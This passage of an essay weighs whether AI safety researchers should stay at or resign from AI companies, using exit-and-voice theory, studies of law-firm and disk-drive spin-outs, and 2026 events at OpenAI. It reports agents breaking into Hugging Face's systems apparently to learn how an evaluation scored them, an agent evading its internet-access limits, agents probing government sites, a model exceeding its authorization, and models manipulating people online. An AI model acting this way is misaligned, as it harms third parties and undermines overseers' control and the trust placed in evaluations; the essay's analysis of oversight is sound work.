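If two of the five leave for unrelated reasons, the other three stay. If a third leaves, the difference rises to 18.4, above 15, so the last two leave as well. The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that the company replaces nobody and that a resignation never changes anyone's mind. But Peter Shor left AT&T Labs partly because earlier departures had isolated him, so departures can contribute to further departures.

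Hirschman also distinguished immigrants, who soon stop caring about the place they left, from émigrés, who keep fighting it from outside. The founders of Fairchild were immigrants in this sense, since they had no reason to care whether Shockley's company improved, while Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton are émigrés. An exit can also come close to voice if it is conspicuous enough, as Coxon's public resignation was. Hirschman's example was the hippies, who withdrew from ordinary society so conspicuously that people took it as an attempt to change that society.

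### Companies that lost people to new firms

Studies of companies that people have left have mostly measured business performance. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used an annual directory of lawyers to follow all 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. Lawyers who had recently worked at another local firm founded 137 of them. Of the 513 firms, 333 failed, which Phillips defined as disappearing from the directory or shrinking to a single lawyer.

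A firm's risk of failure rose more than fourfold just after one of its lawyers left to found another firm, then declined. If we take Phillips's estimates literally, the risk t years later was

e^(1.41 − 0.10t)

times what it would otherwise have been. That is about 4.1 times at first and 2.5 times after five years, and the effect takes about 14 years to disappear.

He allowed for other departures at the same rank, so the result does not simply reflect the loss of a lawyer. Someone who leaves to found a firm may take clients and colleagues along, which someone who retires usually doesn't. The damage was greatest when the founder was one of the partners the old firm was named after. When a junior lawyer left a very small firm to start another, the old firm became less likely to fail. The risk of failure rose about sevenfold if the new firm worked in more than half of the old firm's areas of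 law, but only about one and a half times if it worked in a quarter or fewer.

Campbell, Ganco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (2012), using American census records on legal services. Losing employees to a new firm hurt their former employer more than losing them to an established firm, even after accounting for differences in the employees' quality. High earners were less likely to leave than low earners, but those who did leave were more likely to start a new firm.

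These results may still overstate the harm, because lawyers sometimes leave a firm when they can see it failing. Phillips could not fully rule this out, because the directory listed lawyers and their areas of practice but not profits. Another bias understates the harm. Better firms produce more spin-outs, so a company that loses people is often stronger than average to begin with and better able to survive the loss. Companies seem to expect some harm. Thompson and Klepper cite a history of Intel that describes the company going to great lengths to harass employees who left to start their own firms, although Intel's founders had left Fairchild to do the same.

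Disk-drive makers fared better than the law firms. McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee (2009), in *A Good Riddance?*, found that spin-outs were good overall for the parent company's technology. If the spin-out was technically sophisticated, the parent did worse at first but later overtook companies that had produced no spin-outs. Both effects were larger when the spin-out was more successful.

McKendrick and colleagues think a departure can push a company to change old habits before those habits make it obsolete. A successful spin-out may also help its parent recruit, because ambitious people like to work where successful founders have worked. But not every company recovers. Shockley Semiconductor never made a profit, before or after the eight left.

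OpenAI's history looks more like the disk-drive makers' than the law firms'. Anthropic does nearly everything OpenAI does, and in Phillips's data that kind of spin-out was the most dangerous to the parent firm. Yet OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic was founded and has remained one of the leading AI companies.

These findings don't show whether OpenAI became less safe, because Phillips measured whether firms survived and McKendrick and colleagues measured how advanced their technology was. An AI company could improve on both measures because its most cautious employees had left and nobody was delaying its releases. Also, while a law firm's partners want it to survive, a researcher who resigns because she thinks her employer endangers the public may not be sorry if it grows more slowly.

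### OpenAI's safety staff after 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in spring 2024, gave the best-known estimate of the company's losses. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had been working on the risks of AGI and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up individually, which is roughly what happens to the managers in the table.

Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work counts as safety. His 30 might not have included people who made ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests. The figure also describes the company as it was more than two years ago. OpenAI has not published a count that would show whether it has since replaced the people it lost.

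OpenAI continued to dissolve teams after Superalignment. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, it broke up the group that advised it on its readiness for AGI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team it had set up less than two years earlier, and gave the members other jobs. But a company can close a team without losing its people or ending their work. OpenAI also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in early 2026 to run Preparedness, which assesses whether new models could cause catastrophic harm, so not all the movement of safety researchers has been away from the company.

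Dissolving a team may still weaken its members' say in company decisions. A team's leader can ask for computing power and object to a launch on behalf of the whole group. Once the members are spread across other departments, each has to object alone to managers with other priorities.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its most valuable work several times in 2026. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access. Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the 20 September incident triggered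 this pause, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. OpenAI also notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International.

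After the departures of 2024, OpenAI could still find a dangerous fault in a model and give up a release because of it. The departures may still have done harm, because a company with a larger or more influential safety staff might not have let its agents reach Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the company realized on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Nobody can say whether the researchers who left would have noticed sooner.

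Anthropic's record also makes it harder to blame the departures. It had hired several of the researchers OpenAI lost, yet its models also caused incidents, including some in which they manipulated people on the internet. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided anything as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. So employing many experts who worry about safety evidently doesn't prevent such failures, though it may make them rarer.

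Public pressure may also explain the pauses. It can't have come from Coxon in August, because he did not resign until September, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown later still. The employees' July letter and the publicity about the attack may have had some influence. By the September pause, Sam Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, so carrying on as usual would have been embarrassing.

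The incidents were probably the main reason for the pauses. Each pause followed an incident, and OpenAI had shown no sign of planning either pause beforehand. Even so, somebody inside had to recognize what had happened and persuade the company's leaders to stop. The shelved release is the best evidence that the remaining staff mattered, because OpenAI acted on a test before the model reached the public.

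David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team that autumn anyway. He argued against relying on trial and error, asking readers to imagine AI agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals, The News International reported. A company can't wait for a failure like that and then correct it. This argument applies to OpenAI's pauses, since the company made several of its largest safety decisions only after something had gone wrong. Robinson thought controlling autonomous AI would need a new science, and that new laws alone would not be enough.

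### The case for staying

A researcher inside an AI company can study a model before outsiders know it exists and object before the company commits to releasing it. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had both opportunities. A former employee could have criticized the model only after it was on sale.

Many safety researchers also fear who would replace them. Benton describes former colleagues who feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. How good a reason this is to stay depends on the job. A frontier AI company can probably find another competent engineer to run tests, and if the replacement is nearly as careful, the public loses little. Someone the chief executive has trusted for years would be much harder to replace.

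The same reasoning suggests that people worried about safety should not all work at the company that already listens to them. One more at Anthropic may change very little, while the only person willing to object at a careless company could be extremely valuable if anyone there listens. But that person will often find the job unbearable.

Employees can also speak out as a group. Many signers of the July 2026 letter about slowing down would never have resigned, so the letter gave the public a better idea of how common these worries are than a few departures could. Signing together also made each of them harder to punish.

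It is difficult to name a decision that the letter changed. Voice is usually stronger when the people using it might leave. For example, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. They used that power to restore a chief executive who some critics thought neglected safety. A similar threat over the release of a dangerous model might be just as effective, but a company could probably ignore it if only the safety staff joined in.

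Hirschman thought people sometimes stay too long, and he found American officials extremely reluctant to resign in protest against policies they opposed. Some who doubted the Vietnam War became official dissenters, whose colleagues let them speak, expected the usual objections and carried on. A safety team can end up in the same position, with its warnings included in every launch report but having little effect on the launch. Its members would find this hard to notice because people do listen to them.

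If the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October are right about why they were fired, speaking up inside the company has also become riskier. Whatever the reason, colleagues who expect to lose their jobs for talking to outsiders will probably say less, and staying will then achieve less.

### The case for leaving

Outsiders are more likely to believe a warning from someone who has left, because that person no longer depends on the company for pay or promotion. Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist of the UK government's AI safety institute, wrote in Time that smarter-than-human AI has about a 50% chance of causing human extinction. Evan Hubinger gave a figure above 10% while still employed at Anthropic. A skeptic can dismiss Hubinger's estimate as a boast about his employer's product, but would find it harder to dismiss Irving's that way. Neither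 estimate is a reliable forecast, because nobody has a way to test it.

People who leave can also make those who stay more believable. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, told readers that Hubinger meant what he said. He pointed out that Hubinger had worked on these dangers for almost a decade, since long before anyone could make money from large language models. This is more convincing from someone who has left the company than it would be from Hubinger himself.

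Researchers who are independent of a company can still be biased about it. Hirschman observed that emigrants give up a lot to leave, and then feel a strong need to like the new country and to remember the old one as worse than it was. A researcher who has given up shares and friends to issue a warning has a similar reason to go on believing it. We should be about as wary of these researchers as of people who keep their shares, who have a reason to believe the warning is wrong.

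The gain from public credibility may also shrink as more people resign. A resignation attracts attention partly because it is rare, and the tenth from the same company is unlikely to reach as many people as Coxon's did. Yet each one still removes someone who could argue from inside the company, and in the table, every departure shifts the company's choice more than the one before. So if a group of worried researchers wants to influence a company, its best option may be for one or two well-placed people to leave and the rest to stay.

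### What outsiders can take over

The choice would matter less if outsiders could do the work of those who leave. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best test of this so far. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how an evaluation was scoring them, not to steal the answers. A company's safety team would normally work out why its agents had behaved as they did, but METR showed that outsiders with enough access could do it too.

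But METR began its work after the attack, at OpenAI's request, and published its findings about six weeks after the agents broke in. An inside team could have acted within hours if it had noticed the break-in. METR also relied on OpenAI for records and could not order the company to change anything.

Evaluators who work inside the companies might solve part of this problem. Anthropic promised in September to admit them on a continuing basis, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. They could examine a model during training and warn the public without fearing for a promotion, so they would have much of an employee's access and much of a former employee's independence. But the companies could still decide what evaluators may see and publish, and because a company can withdraw its promise, the promise is least reliable when an evaluator has found something serious.

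Benton hopes independent checks will change the companies' incentives so that they can address the risks. He wants them to report near misses as well as accidents, disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, and let independent assessors check their safety plans against minimum standards. He would consider it a success if AI kept improving at today's pace instead of accelerating.

Even good evaluators would not replace everything a safety team does. They can find that a model deceives its users, but somebody still has to work out how to train it differently, usually with computing power and data that only the company has. Somebody at the company also has to take the findings seriously enough to delay a release. Evaluators recruit some of their best people from the companies' safety teams, as METR did with Benton, so the more they hire, the fewer people may be left inside to act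 on their reports.
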